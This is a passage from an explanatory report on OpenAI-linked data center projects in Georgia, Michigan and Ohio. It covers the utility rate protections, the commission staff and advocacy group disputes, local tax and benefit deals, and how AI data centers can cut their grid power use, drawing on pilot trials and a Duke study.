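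The projected benefit to other customers dates from a settlement in December 2025. In return for approval of its expansion, Georgia Power agreed to use revenue from large customers to hold down their rates. Discover Walker's *Georgia PSC Approves Georgia Power Expansion Plan Amid Focus on Customer Costs* puts the benefit at $556 million a year or more. Georgia Power raised the figure in August 2026 to win approval of the OpenAI contract. *Georgia Power’s 3.2-GW OpenAI Power Deal Approved* reports the new total as $2.847 billion over three years.

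| Georgia Power's estimate for 2029–2031 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, per year | $556 million | about $950 million |
| Typical household, per month | $8.50 | $15 |
| Typical household, per year | $102 | $180 |
| Per kilowatt-hour | 0.85 cents | 1.5 cents |

A "typical" household here uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, though many use far more in summer. If all 2.8 million of Georgia Power's customers were typical households, they would save a total of $504 million a year, so much of the $950 million must go to businesses and to homes that use more electricity.

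FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* describes the same $950 million as extra revenue from large-load contracts. Revenue becomes savings only after the utility has paid the cost of serving those customers. The $950 million looks too small to be everything those customers will pay. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI's campus alone would owe about $1.7 billion a year at full power. Georgia Power has probably subtracted some costs already, and the real benefit depends on which costs it subtracted.

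The joint letter published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) sets out the conditions attached to the $15. Georgia Power's base rates are frozen until the end of 2028, and in July of that year it will propose new ones for 2029 to 2031. To set rates, the commission estimates how much money the utility needs, subtracts what it expects large customers to pay, and spreads the rest over everyone else. Georgia Power has agreed to assume a minimum amount of new revenue from large customers. If they bring in less, the utility should lose the difference, because everyone else's rates will already be based on that minimum.

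That protection is useful, but it covers only the revenue side of the calculation. Suppose a household pays $150 a month now, and new plants, storm repairs and fuel would add $25. With $15 of "downward pressure," as Georgia Power calls it, the bill would still rise to $160. The customer would pay $10 more even though the utility had kept its promise. Both AJC and The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) warned that the promise doesn't guarantee lower bills.

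The $15 also applies only to the extent that the commission approves enough large contracts to use the new power plants. If the demand doesn't appear, the older figure of $8.50 is safer to expect. The promise ends in 2031, a year before Georgia Power delivers the last of the campus's power and more than 20 years before the agreement runs out.

### The warnings from commission staff

Commission staff were among the first to warn that the expansion could raise bills. They testified in 2025 that Georgia Power had not signed contracts with all the data centers it expected, and that without them it could end up with plants nobody needed, according to T&D World's *Georgia PSC approves stipulated agreement for new power generation capacity*. The news aggregator Particle News reports in *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal* that staff at first urged the commission to approve only about a third of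 the request. They accepted nearly all of it after negotiating the $8.50 and other protections, and the commission approved the plan unanimously. Perkins Coie says customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion for it over several decades.

Staff were ready to object to the OpenAI contract as well on August 13, a day before their deadline, but held off when Georgia Power agreed to treat July 27 as the contract's filing date. The Current's *The Tide* (2026) reports that this gave both sides until August 26 to keep negotiating.

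Georgia Power's main concession was agreeing not to ask customers below 100 megawatts, including all households, to cover the shortfall if data centers leave early. The joint letter defines the shortfall as the forecast cost of serving all the data centers minus the revenue they bring in, then subtracts exit payments and whatever the utility saves or earns by using the capacity elsewhere. For example, if the forecast cost is $10 billion, revenue is $8 billion, exit payments are $1 billion and resold capacity brings in $500 million, Georgia Power can't seek the remaining $500 million from households.

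However, the shortfall that Georgia Power agreed not to recover is based on forecast costs. If the plants in this example end up costing $12 billion, it doesn't include the extra $2 billion. The commission could still refuse to let households be charged for that amount, since its 2025 rules say that existing customers shouldn't bear any of the cost of adding large ones. But that would take a decision in a future rate case, which the utility would probably contest.

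Staff concluded in the same letter that the contracts protect other customers. They had read the OpenAI contract and questioned the company repeatedly, so their judgment deserves more weight than that of anyone working from press releases. They also had more leverage than most county officials do, because Georgia Power needed their approval by a fixed date.

### What consumer and environmental groups wanted

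In August, before the concessions, the environmental group NRDC, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy sent a joint letter asking staff to object to the contract (NRDC, 2026). The groups wanted OpenAI to commit to at least 20 years, and the 25-year term Georgia Power announced appears to meet that demand. But they also noted that utilities often pay off equipment over 30 years or more. If OpenAI left when its term ended in the 2050s, other customers could have to cover the remaining payments.

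The groups also wanted OpenAI to pay for at least 80% of the power it has reserved, or about 2,570 megawatts, whether or not it uses that much. Otherwise, Georgia Power could be left with plants and lines it built for a full campus if the campus is half empty. The commission's rules do require a minimum bill, but the amount in OpenAI's contract is secret, as is the collateral. The groups cited a Virginia rule that requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, with a discount of up to 70% for customers with good credit. At that rate, OpenAI would have to put up between $1.4 billion and $4.8 billion.

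The most serious objection from NRDC and its allies concerns how Georgia divides the cost of power plants. Each customer group's portion is based on its share of demand during 12 peak hours, one in each month. The total being divided includes the cost of a new plant even if one customer made it necessary. NRDC and its allies estimate that households could pay roughly half the cost of plants built for OpenAI, and small businesses a further share.

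OpenAI's cuts in power use could make this worse. If the campus cut its use by 1,000 megawatts during those 12 hours, its measured demand would fall by nearly a third, and everyone else's share of the cost would rise. That would be fair if the cuts allowed Georgia Power to build fewer plants, but not if it built them anyway. The minimum bill should limit the problem, because the commission's rules require it to recover the cost of generation and transmission for the new customer. However, the public can't see the numbers that determine whether it recovers all of that cost.

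The groups' reactions to the revised deal were mixed. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, told AJC that the deal appears to bring some benefits but rests on "theoretical assumptions," and that the letter is "full of 'ifs'." Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked what would happen if a data center needed less power than it had reserved and Georgia Power couldn't find another buyer. In a statement in CleanTechnica's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026), she also said that Georgia Power still hadn't explained how it calculates the cost of serving data centers. Georgia Conservation Voters said the deal might be the most advanced regulation of data centers in the country, if a majority of commissioners is willing to enforce it in the 2028 rate case.

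The commissioners never voted on the contract. According to The Current's *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (2026), their rules require Georgia Power to submit any data center contract above 100 megawatts 30 days before signing it, but don't require a vote. OpenAI's contract is 32 times that size. NRDC and its allies suggested a mandatory vote above 500 megawatts or $1 billion, which seems reasonable for a 25-year decision. Commissioners from both parties endorsed the revised agreement, though, including Alicia Johnson, a Democrat whose district includes Effingham County and who had pressed for closer scrutiny.

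OpenAI wrote in July that residents' electricity rates "will not go up" because of the project, a stronger promise than Georgia Power has made. Residents would need the cost figures from the 2028 rate case to check this.

### What OpenAI pays locally

Over the life of the project, OpenAI has promised $80 million in community benefits, separate from its taxes, for local priorities such as schools, health care and public safety. OpenAI hasn't said how many years that covers. If the money is spread over the 25 years of the power agreement, it comes to $3.2 million a year. The total is 0.4% of the $20 billion that county leaders say the project will cost.

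The best-known payment so far is $4.8 million to give the county's 14,000 students free breakfasts and lunches, or about $340 each. WSB-TV's *OpenAI $4.8M grant provides student meals for Effingham County families* (2026) reports that the grant covers the 2026–27 school year. Families benefit two years before the campus opens, and children will eat the meals whether or not OpenAI keeps its other promises. But continuing the meals would use up the $80 million in less than 17 years and leave nothing for hospitals or firefighters. The school district will have to decide by next summer whether to ask for more money or start charging again.

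OpenAI also offered college and technical students across Georgia $100 each in credits for Codex, its coding tool, up to a total of $71 million, enough for 710,000 students. The credits may be useful, but they shouldn't count as money for Effingham County, because students elsewhere in Georgia will get most of them and they presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

Taxes will probably matter more to the county than any of these gifts. OpenAI expects to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes and to become the county's largest taxpayer. Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) reported that the development authority approved tax relief for the project on August 31, together with a $90 million deal for the county and its schools. To judge that deal, residents would need to know what OpenAI would have paid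 without the relief. *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (Lee, 2026) found that local agencies had promised to pass some of the money on to homeowners but had not said how much would be left.

OpenAI promised Effingham County an annual public audit by an independent firm, which is not on the common list in its national Compact. An auditor could check the community payments fairly easily from bank records. The electricity promises would be harder to check, because the auditor would need to see the secret contract and the campus's meter data. If Georgia Power and OpenAI allowed that, the audit could report how often the utility asked the campus to cut its power use and how many megawatts the campus cut.

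## How an AI data center cuts its power use when the grid is strained

A data center can draw less power from the grid by computing less or by running its chips on batteries and generators. In several trials, software cut the power use of a group of AI chips by a quarter or more without slowing the most urgent work. But the trials whose sizes were published used only about 100 to 130 kilowatts, while OpenAI has agreed to cut up to 1,000 megawatts in Georgia.

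### From the utility's signal to a smaller load

A utility or grid operator first sends the site an electronic instruction. According to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius on a trial in London, a useful instruction specifies when the cut starts, how deep it is, how long it lasts, and how quickly the load must fall and may rise again. For example, a utility might ask for 25% less power from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m., with 15 minutes to reduce the load and 15 minutes to restore it.

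Software at the data center then chooses which jobs to slow. To make this possible, someone must first label each job by how much delay its owner will accept. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix with four such labels. The strictest allowed no loss of speed, and the others allowed average losses of up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. A simulator predicted how much power each job would use under each possible restriction, and the software applied a combination that met the utility's target without exceeding any job's limit.

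Restoring a data center's power use after a cut needs as much care as reducing it. If every delayed job restarts at once, the site creates a new surge just as the grid is recovering. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that many data centers could do this at the same time. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the grid operator and the data center agree in advance on how the site will remove and restore its load, with live data to verify it.

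Such agreements are not yet standard. In June, Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines. In September, Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the startup Emerald AI, whose software ran the Phoenix and London trials, founded an alliance to promote flexible data centers (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*).

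### Slowing, pausing and moving the work

The fastest way to compute less is to cap each chip's power, which lowers its voltage and speed within seconds. In Phoenix, deep caps slowed computing much more than shallow ones, which had little effect. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was more sensitive to moderate caps than fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. This is a drawback for OpenAI, which wants very large sites partly for training.

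Software can also pause a training job after saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands, so that the job can resume later without losing progress. The operator loses the computing that the chips would have done during the pause. Idle chips still use power, though. Mughees and colleagues put a training site's idle load at 20% to 25% of its full load, so a 3,210-megawatt campus would have to idle about 40% of its chips to save 1,000 megawatts. The operator could instead let a job continue on fewer chips, which also requires a checkpoint.

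The operator can postpone batch jobs for a few hours. These are tasks that nobody is waiting for, such as sorting a million documents overnight. But a campus that runs at full power around the clock has no quiet hours to catch up, so each postponed job delays another and the site never recovers the lost computing.

ChatGPT users expect quick replies, so an operator can't hold their questions for hours until a heat wave eases. It can send them to a data center in another region, though arranging this for a large number of users takes minutes or longer. Emerald AI reports a demonstration that moved requests from Virginia to Chicago to relieve a winter peak in Virginia while keeping replies fast. The receiving data center needs spare chips, and it uses more electricity when it takes on the extra requests. Chicago and northern Virginia belong to the same regional grid, PJM, so the move could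 relieve crowded power lines in Virginia but not a shortage of power plants across the region.

How much a site can cut depends on whether it mostly trains AI models or answers users' requests. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, cites an estimate that answering requests accounts for about 60% of an AI model's yearly electricity use and training for 30%. A campus that mostly trains models could give up power more easily than one that mostly serves users. Users are also most active during the day, when air conditioners add to the load on the grid. OpenAI does not appear to have announced what mix of training and serving users it plans for Georgia.

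Turning down the cooling would help less. At the efficiency Mughees and colleagues assume for AI sites, cooling and other overhead together use only 9% to 17% of the energy, though Norris and colleagues put cooling alone at 30% to 40% of a data center's energy use. The chips also still need most of that cooling while they work.

### Batteries and generators

A site with its own source of power can take less from the grid and keep computing. Data centers already have batteries that carry the servers through a power failure until backup generators start. These batteries can respond within milliseconds, but even larger battery systems typically last only two to four hours. Replacing 1,000 megawatts for four hours would take 4,000 megawatt-hours of storage. The operator would then have to recharge the batteries, which is a problem if the grid is short of power again the next morning.

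Generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Mughees and colleagues report that fast gas turbines and engines can raise output by 20 to 60 megawatts a minute, so a site with several of them could replace 1,000 megawatts of grid power in minutes. Generators also emit carbon dioxide and other pollutants. Many data centers have diesel generators that operators are supposed to use only rarely. The Nicholas Institute at Duke notes a concern that these would run more often if grid operators disconnected data centers at peak times. Supplying 1,000 megawatts from diesel for 50 hours would emit about 35,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, at roughly 0.7 tons per megawatt-hour.

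Any method that lowers a site's demand on the grid can satisfy the grid operator, but the choice of method also affects the neighbors. If a campus meets its promise by running hundreds of generators on a hot afternoon, other customers keep their air conditioning, while people across the road get the noise and exhaust. A local agreement could prevent this by limiting how many hours the generators may run.

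| Method | How fast it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap chip power | Seconds | Slower work, especially under deep caps |
| Pause training or give it fewer chips | Seconds to minutes, including the checkpoint | Lost computing |
| Postpone batch jobs | Minutes | Late results |
| Move user requests to another region | Minutes to hours | Spare chips and more power use elsewhere |
| Use batteries | Milliseconds to seconds | Equipment, and power to recharge |
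| Use gas or diesel generators | Seconds to minutes | Fuel, noise and emissions |

### Why OpenAI says the industry has given up the "five nines"

Operators built data centers for 99.999% availability because customers such as banks can't tolerate interruptions and may be entitled to compensation when they occur. Norris and colleagues cite the risk of these penalties as one reason data centers have rarely taken part in demand response. Another reason is that utilities paid too little to make participation worthwhile.

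McCarrick told Geman that the rival had still defended the standard a year earlier, but added, "I don't think anybody's doing that now." He credited better technology, feedback from communities and a change in the industry's thinking. The prospect of connecting sooner probably matters too, because Norris and colleagues report that some utilities quote waits of seven to ten years for a large new connection.

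A data center can give up the five nines (99.999% availability) and still run almost all the time. Availability measures whether the servers are working, and a site that slows some of its training for three hours can still answer every user. Even if the site shut down completely for 50 hours in a year, it would be available 99.4% of the time. OpenAI can choose to finish its own training run two days late, but a cloud company that rents computers to a hospital can't choose to delay the hospital's work.

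The electrical equipment in many data centers is still designed to put uptime first. In July 2026, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia caused data centers to drop more than 3,000 megawatts of load from the PJM grid within seconds. Voltage rose across the region until operators brought it back to normal. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) compares the event with a similar one in 2024, when data centers moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their backup systems after a fault. Switching to backup protects the servers, but the sudden loss of demand can leave the grid with far too much generation and make it unstable. Data centers can clearly shed huge loads quickly, but to be useful to the grid, they have to do so when the operator asks and by the amount requested.

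### The trials in Phoenix, London and Oregon

Emerald AI ran the Phoenix trial in May 2025 with Oracle, NVIDIA, the utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The trial used 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in a commercial Oracle data center. On two days, timed to peak demand at two local utilities, the software cut the chips' power by 25% over 15 minutes, held it there for three hours, and let it rise gradually without going above its earlier level, as the test required. No job lost more speed than its label allowed.

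The team ran 33 experiments covering 212 jobs and reports that every experiment met its targets. The tests included a harder case, in which one of the four mixes of work reserved 14 of 32 servers for answering requests that the software was not allowed to slow. But the team had measured each job's power use beforehand, which an operator with constantly changing work could not always do. It also measured only the chips' power use, not the whole building's.

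The London trial lacked some of these advantages. For five days in December 2025, Emerald AI's software controlled 96 newer NVIDIA chips in a data center run by the cloud company Nebius, while jobs started and stopped at random. EPRI and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by 30% in under 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held a 10% cut for more than ten hours while the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of normal speed.

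One of the surprise requests simulated the events of August 9, 2019, when Britain lost 1,380 megawatts of generation within seconds. Automatic equipment then disconnected about 1,000 megawatts of demand to protect the rest of the grid, and about 1.1 million customers lost power. A single campus able to drop 1,000 megawatts in time could in principle have spared those customers. The London trial ran only fine-tuning jobs, so it did not test how power reductions would affect people waiting for answers.

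In March 2026, Emerald AI announced its largest joint test with NVIDIA, in Hillsboro, Oregon. The local utility, Portland General Electric, sent requests based on real weather. The system cut its load by 20% for freezing rain. In a re-enactment of the June 2021 heat wave, it cut at least 25% for more than six hours on each of three consecutive days. It also responded to a 24-hour emergency. These are the most relevant tests for a long cold spell, but the announcement doesn't include the size of the cluster or how much the system cut its load during the 24-hour emergency.

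Emerald AI helped write the reports on all these trials, and NVIDIA's investment arm owns part of Emerald AI. Both companies profit if utilities come to trust the software. The utilities helped set the targets, which makes the results more credible, and the Phoenix results later passed peer review at *Nature Energy*.

### How far the trials are from 1,000 megawatts

| Site | Size | Size of cut | How many such cuts make 1,000 MW |
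|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2025 | About 100 kW of chips | About 25 kW | 40,000 |
| London, 2025 | 130 kW | Up to 52 kW | 19,000 |
| Aurora, Virginia (planned) | 96 MW | 24 MW, if it cuts 25% | 42 |

Aurora, in Manassas, would be the first test at the scale of a whole AI data center. It was under construction in October 2025, according to Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025). NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* gives 2026 as its launch year, but neither company appears to have published results from it. The City of Santa Clara, California, also plans a pilot at a data center of several megawatts where NVIDIA runs its own work.

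Some of the scaling should be easy, because a large campus consists of many clusters and an operator can run the same software on each. Fluctuations in individual jobs also matter less when there are thousands of them. But a campus may devote most of its chips to one giant training run, in which all of them have to keep pace with each other, leaving little low-priority work to cut back. According to the London report, a 100-megawatt site also has to coordinate its cooling with its computing. A cluster of three racks is hardly a test of that.

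Bitcoin miners provide better evidence of how large the cuts can be. Norris and colleagues report that miners had registered more than 750 megawatts of load with the Texas grid operator as demand it could control, and that one company at times cut its use by 95%. In one month, that company earned more from demand response than from mining. But a miner can stop at any moment and lose only the coins it would have earned, whereas a shutdown at OpenAI could interrupt service to users or delay research.

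Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and elsewhere. By March 2026, it had signed contracts with several US utilities for a total of 1,000 megawatts of demand response (Terrell, 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*), which is as much as OpenAI has promised from one campus.

### What 50 hours a year are worth

A steady 1,000-megawatt load uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year. Switching it off for 50 hours would cut that by 50 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.6%.

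Those hours can matter far more to the grid than the 0.6% figure suggests, because a utility has to build for its highest demand. Suppose a utility can supply 10,000 megawatts and its existing customers need more than 9,000 for only 50 hours a year. With the plants it has, it could serve a new 1,000-megawatt customer for the rest of the year. To serve that customer during those 50 hours too, it might need another 1,000 megawatts of plants, which would sit idle more than 99% of the time. This is why Georgia Power expects the agreement with OpenAI to let it invest in fewer new plants.

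Leaving a gigawatt of data center capacity idle for 50 hours a year would cost OpenAI roughly $57 million. Stargate's original budget was $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for equipment that ages quickly, which comes to about $1.1 million an hour over an assumed five years. Georgia Power's current expansion costs an average of about $1.7 billion per gigawatt, which is also about $57 million a year over 30 years. Interest and maintenance would add to that, so the cut is probably cheaper than building a plant to run for only those hours, though not by a huge margin.

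OpenAI would gain much more computing time by connecting early than it would lose by cutting power when the grid is strained. If a promise to make those cuts lets it switch on a gigawatt of capacity one year sooner, it gains 8,760 hours of computing, about as much as it would lose in 175 years at 50 hours of cuts a year.

### The Duke estimate of spare room on the grid

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the whole country could serve this way. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak load, and assumed each area could always meet the highest summer and winter demand it had already experienced. They then added a constant new load to each area and calculated how much electricity that load would have to give up to keep total demand below those peaks. They raised the load until the amount given up reached a chosen share of the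 load's yearly use.

| Share of yearly use given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

US grids have room for new demand because much of their capacity goes unused most of the time. In a typical area, average demand was 53% of the peak. Even the smallest estimate of this room, 76 gigawatts, exceeds the 65 gigawatts of data center growth by 2029 in a forecast cited in the study.

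Most cuts would be partial. At the 0.5% level, the new load would lose the equivalent of 44 hours at full power, spread over 177 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter. The trials in Phoenix and Oregon achieved cuts of that size. But in 22 of the 177 hours, the new load would have to fall by more than half. OpenAI's maximum cut in Georgia is 31% of the campus's full demand, which would not be enough in those hours unless other large customers cut more.

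The headroom is also limited in any one place. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power and two other utilities, could take 7.7 gigawatts at the 0.5% level and 9.3 at 1%. Georgia Power alone has counted 12.4 gigawatts of commitments from large projects. If all of those projects are built, flexibility could meet only part of the growth in demand, even if every customer were fully flexible.

The study leaves out transmission lines and the limits on how fast power plants can start and change their output. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are therefore not an accurate estimate of how much load anyone could connect. Mughees and colleagues make the same point about individual sites, since a region with plenty of power plants may have little room at the substation a developer wants to use. The study also ignores the reserve capacity that utilities keep above their highest expected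 demand, which makes its totals too low. It is hard to tell which error is larger without modeling the lines.

The study also counts switching to on-site generators as a cut, so its 98 gigawatts could involve burning diesel and gas for many hours.

Companies have since repeated the result with fewer qualifications. NVIDIA claims on its page that data centers could use 100 gigawatts of existing capacity "immediately," which the Duke study does not support. Colangelo and colleagues write that cutting a quarter of the load for up to 200 hours a year, which they call "far less than 1% of the time," would make room for as much as 100 gigawatts. But 200 hours is 2.3% of the year, though the electricity lost is only about 0.6% of the year's total. Both 100-gigawatt figures are close to the study's middle estimate and look like restatements of it rather than new estimates, which would have to include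 the transmission network.

### When flexible demand is not enough

A long cold spell is the hardest case. Three days of extreme cold last 72 hours, which is more than the whole allowance in the 50-hour example, and heating demand may stay high all night. Batteries would run out on the first morning. On-site gas generators could keep running only if gas kept arriving, and homes and power plants also need more gas in cold weather. Events like this are hard to see in the Duke study's average cuts of about two hours, because many short cuts pull the average down.

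Software could keep some of the work paused for three days, and the Oregon trial suggests that it can at least repeat a long cut. But OpenAI would lose far more computing over three days than in a shorter cut, and a contract might limit the total hours of cuts. If the utility had used most of those hours on summer afternoons, it could have too few left for a January storm.

A campus that uses less power when demand on the whole grid peaks can still overload the line or substation that serves it, possibly at times when the rest of the region has plenty of power. Cutting power use helps if the overload is rare or happens only when another line fails. If the line is too small for the campus on an ordinary day, a bigger one has to be built.

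OpenAI has acknowledged that flexibility can't replace new supply and transmission. In an earlier filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, OpenAI promoted a "Grid Flexibility Initiative" but claimed only that cutting power use at peak times could "trim" the need for new infrastructure.

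## The Michigan and Ohio sites that OpenAI uses but does not own

In Saline Township, Michigan, and Pike County, Ohio, other companies are building and will own the data centers that OpenAI plans to use. The National Community Compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, so it applies to neither site. Saline Township's residents still have better protection against higher electricity bills than the Compact offers, because a state regulator attached conditions to the site's power contract. In Pike County, work on the land has begun, but the local government is still negotiating the most important terms.

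### How Saline Township came to accept "The Barn"

The Michigan project, known as The Barn, will have 2.2 million square feet of buildings on a 575-acre site, according to WDIV's *Michigan regulators approve DTE contract for massive Saline Township data center* (2025). The site was farmland south of Ann Arbor. Related Digital is developing the project for Oracle, which will supply the computing power to OpenAI.

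Related sued the township, saying that officials were trying to keep the project out. A county judge approved a settlement in October, about a week before the companies announced the project, as Gander Newsroom (2025) reported. The court order let the data center go ahead and gave the township some protections. It also required the township to grant a 12-year, 50% tax break.

*Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) describes another dispute over the tax break this summer. The parties had settled when the project was valued at $4.8 billion. By July it was valued at $43 billion, probably because the later figure counts much more of the computing equipment, and the developer wanted the tax break to apply to all of it. That would have been worth $147 million a year. Residents spoke against it for nearly two hours at each of two meetings. Township supervisor Tom Hammond told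 them that denying the tax break and stopping the development would violate the court order.

On July 14 the board complied at much lower cost by approving the 50% cut on only the original $4.8 billion, which makes the cut worth less than $20 million a year. The township had lost its power to refuse the data center, but careful reading of the settlement appears to have saved local governments and schools well over $100 million a year. Neither OpenAI's January plan for Stargate sites nor the Compact's common list limits the tax breaks a developer may request, so none of OpenAI's promises would have secured these savings.

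### The power contract with DTE

DTE Energy's electric utility will supply the site with 1,383 megawatts. The utility's contract is with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, so OpenAI is not a party to it. The Michigan Public Service Commission unanimously approved the contract on December 18, 2025, with conditions set out in its *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025).

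| Term | DTE's usual terms for large customers | Contract for the Saline site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 5 years | 19 years |
| Minimum bill, as a share of contracted demand | 50–60% | 80% |
| Payment for leaving early | None stated | Up to 10 years of minimum bills |

Green Chile will have to pay for about 1,106 megawatts even if half the site's servers are idle. If the minimum bill were $200 million a year (an invented figure) and the data center closed after five years, the remaining 14 years of minimum bills would total $2.8 billion, but Green Chile would owe at most $2 billion for leaving. To address this kind of gap, the commission's main condition requires DTE to bear any cost of serving the data center that it cannot recover from Green Chile. At the meeting, one commissioner described DTE as carrying all the risk if the company fails to pay, WXYZ reported.

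This condition is stronger than OpenAI's promise of financial assurances because it doesn't depend on the amount of collateral, and the regulator can enforce it every time DTE asks to raise rates. It also seems broader than the protection in Georgia, since it refers to costs that DTE can't recover, while the Georgia utility's concession is based on forecast costs. DTE could still argue in a later case that it built a plant for everyone and not for the data center. To make that harder, the commission ordered DTE to show in its next long-term plan what resources it would need with and without the site.

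DTE would also build batteries with a capacity of 1,383 megawatts, matching the site's full demand, and Green Chile would pay for them over 15 years. The batteries would help at peak times but would not increase the total electricity supply. The payments would end four years before the supply contract's minimum term does, and by then the batteries may need replacing.

If DTE has to cut customers off because it lacks power, it must cut the data center first. Unlike OpenAI's offer in Georgia, this rule isn't limited to about a third of the load. But the commission notes that Michigan has had no such emergency from a shortage of generation since its regional power market began. The rule protects households in a rare crisis but does little to reduce the number of power plants DTE needs in an ordinary summer.

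DTE calculates that the contract will give its other customers a net benefit of about $300 million, mainly because the data center will share fixed costs that they now pay alone. The commission accepted that there would be a benefit, and its chair, Dan Scripps, said the contracts "show a net financial benefit to DTE's other customers," according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025). The commission's announcement gives no period for the $300 million, so households can't work out a monthly saving from it.

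### Why critics wanted a full hearing

*MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the commission received more than 5,000 online comments and that more than 800 people attended a virtual hearing. Many objected to the procedure as much as to the deal. The commission had approved the contracts *ex parte*, without a contested case, which would have let outside parties demand documents and cross-examine the utility's witnesses.

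Planet Detroit (2025) reported that residents and some lawmakers had asked for a contested case to examine the risks to bills, reliability and Michigan's climate law. They also wanted it to examine the cost of equipment that DTE might no longer need if the site used less power than planned. State Attorney General Dana Nessel argued that the public versions of the contracts were too heavily redacted to prove the companies' claims. In *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE's Saline Township Data Center Power Plan*, the Environmental Law & Policy Center complained that staff's review of the unredacted file had replaced "meaningful public review."

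The commission replied that it had read all the redacted material. It also said that Michigan law allows ex parte approval when a contract won't raise other customers' rates, and that it had approved special contracts for Ford and the University of Michigan this way. That answer is legally reasonable, but it assumes that other customers won't pay more, which is what Nessel wanted tested. The public did learn more than it has in Georgia, where the minimum bill in OpenAI's contract is still secret.

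The climate objection is partly about money too. Michigan requires utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources, so a large new customer increases the amount of renewable power DTE has to buy. If DTE recovered the cost through an equal charge on every meter, a small house would pay as much as the data center. The commission told DTE to work out alternatives to such a charge, both for this cost and for the cost of meeting the state's energy-saving targets. The commission has not yet decided who will pay.

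It also has no authority over where companies build data centers or how much water they use. The site needed a separate state permit for its effects on wetlands, streams and a floodplain. Residents worried about water and bills therefore had to make their case to two agencies, which held hearings on the same Thursday.

### Construction and continuing protests in Michigan

Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone said in April 2026 that they had secured financing and that major construction was "well underway" (Michigan Public, *Saline Township data center*, 2026). Litigation over the power contracts was continuing at the time. By June, about 700 union tradespeople were due to work under a project labor agreement, which sets pay and working conditions for a whole project in advance (Obando, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, 2026).

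Opponents have kept protesting. People held signs against data centers at the township's July meetings, and on July 30 demonstrators gathered in the nearby city of Saline for a "Honk For Democracy" protest. In September, Oracle described a closed-loop cooling system that needs filling once and repeated that it would cover its own electricity costs and pay for emissions-free battery storage, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026). Oracle's promises matter more than OpenAI's to people living near The Barn, because Oracle's subsidiary signed the power contract.

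### Eight gigawatts around a former uranium plant

The Ohio project is several times larger. Under the 20-year lease it signed in August, OpenAI will use about 8 gigawatts of the planned 10-gigawatt PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. The 8 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment, and cooling will require additional power. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity is ready to lease. NVIDIA is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and will help it obtain credit to pay for the land, power supply and empty buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

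Most of the data center would stand on private land next to the old Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium for weapons and power stations for decades. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a filing with the federal Permitting Council, gives the location as about 2,700 acres of this private land. Only two of the 17 planned buildings or complexes are on federal property, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). Politicians have nevertheless presented the project as a new use for the site of the plant. The Department of Energy announced it there in March at a groundbreaking attended by SoftBank's chief executive and the US commerce secretary (Newsday, 2026). The case for reusing damaged land therefore applies to only a small part of the campus.

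The location is also still changing. Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, found that SB Energy had cut the area in its state permit application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. The Permitting Council said that the company had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site, which delayed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. SB Energy gave several reasons, including wanting the parcels to be next to each other. It still plans 10 gigawatts but says that "not all projects are in this permit application," so residents can't tell from the application where the other projects will go.

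In mid-November, grading was starting on a limited area that needed no further permits. SB Energy expected to begin building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year.

### Who pays for the Ohio power plants and lines

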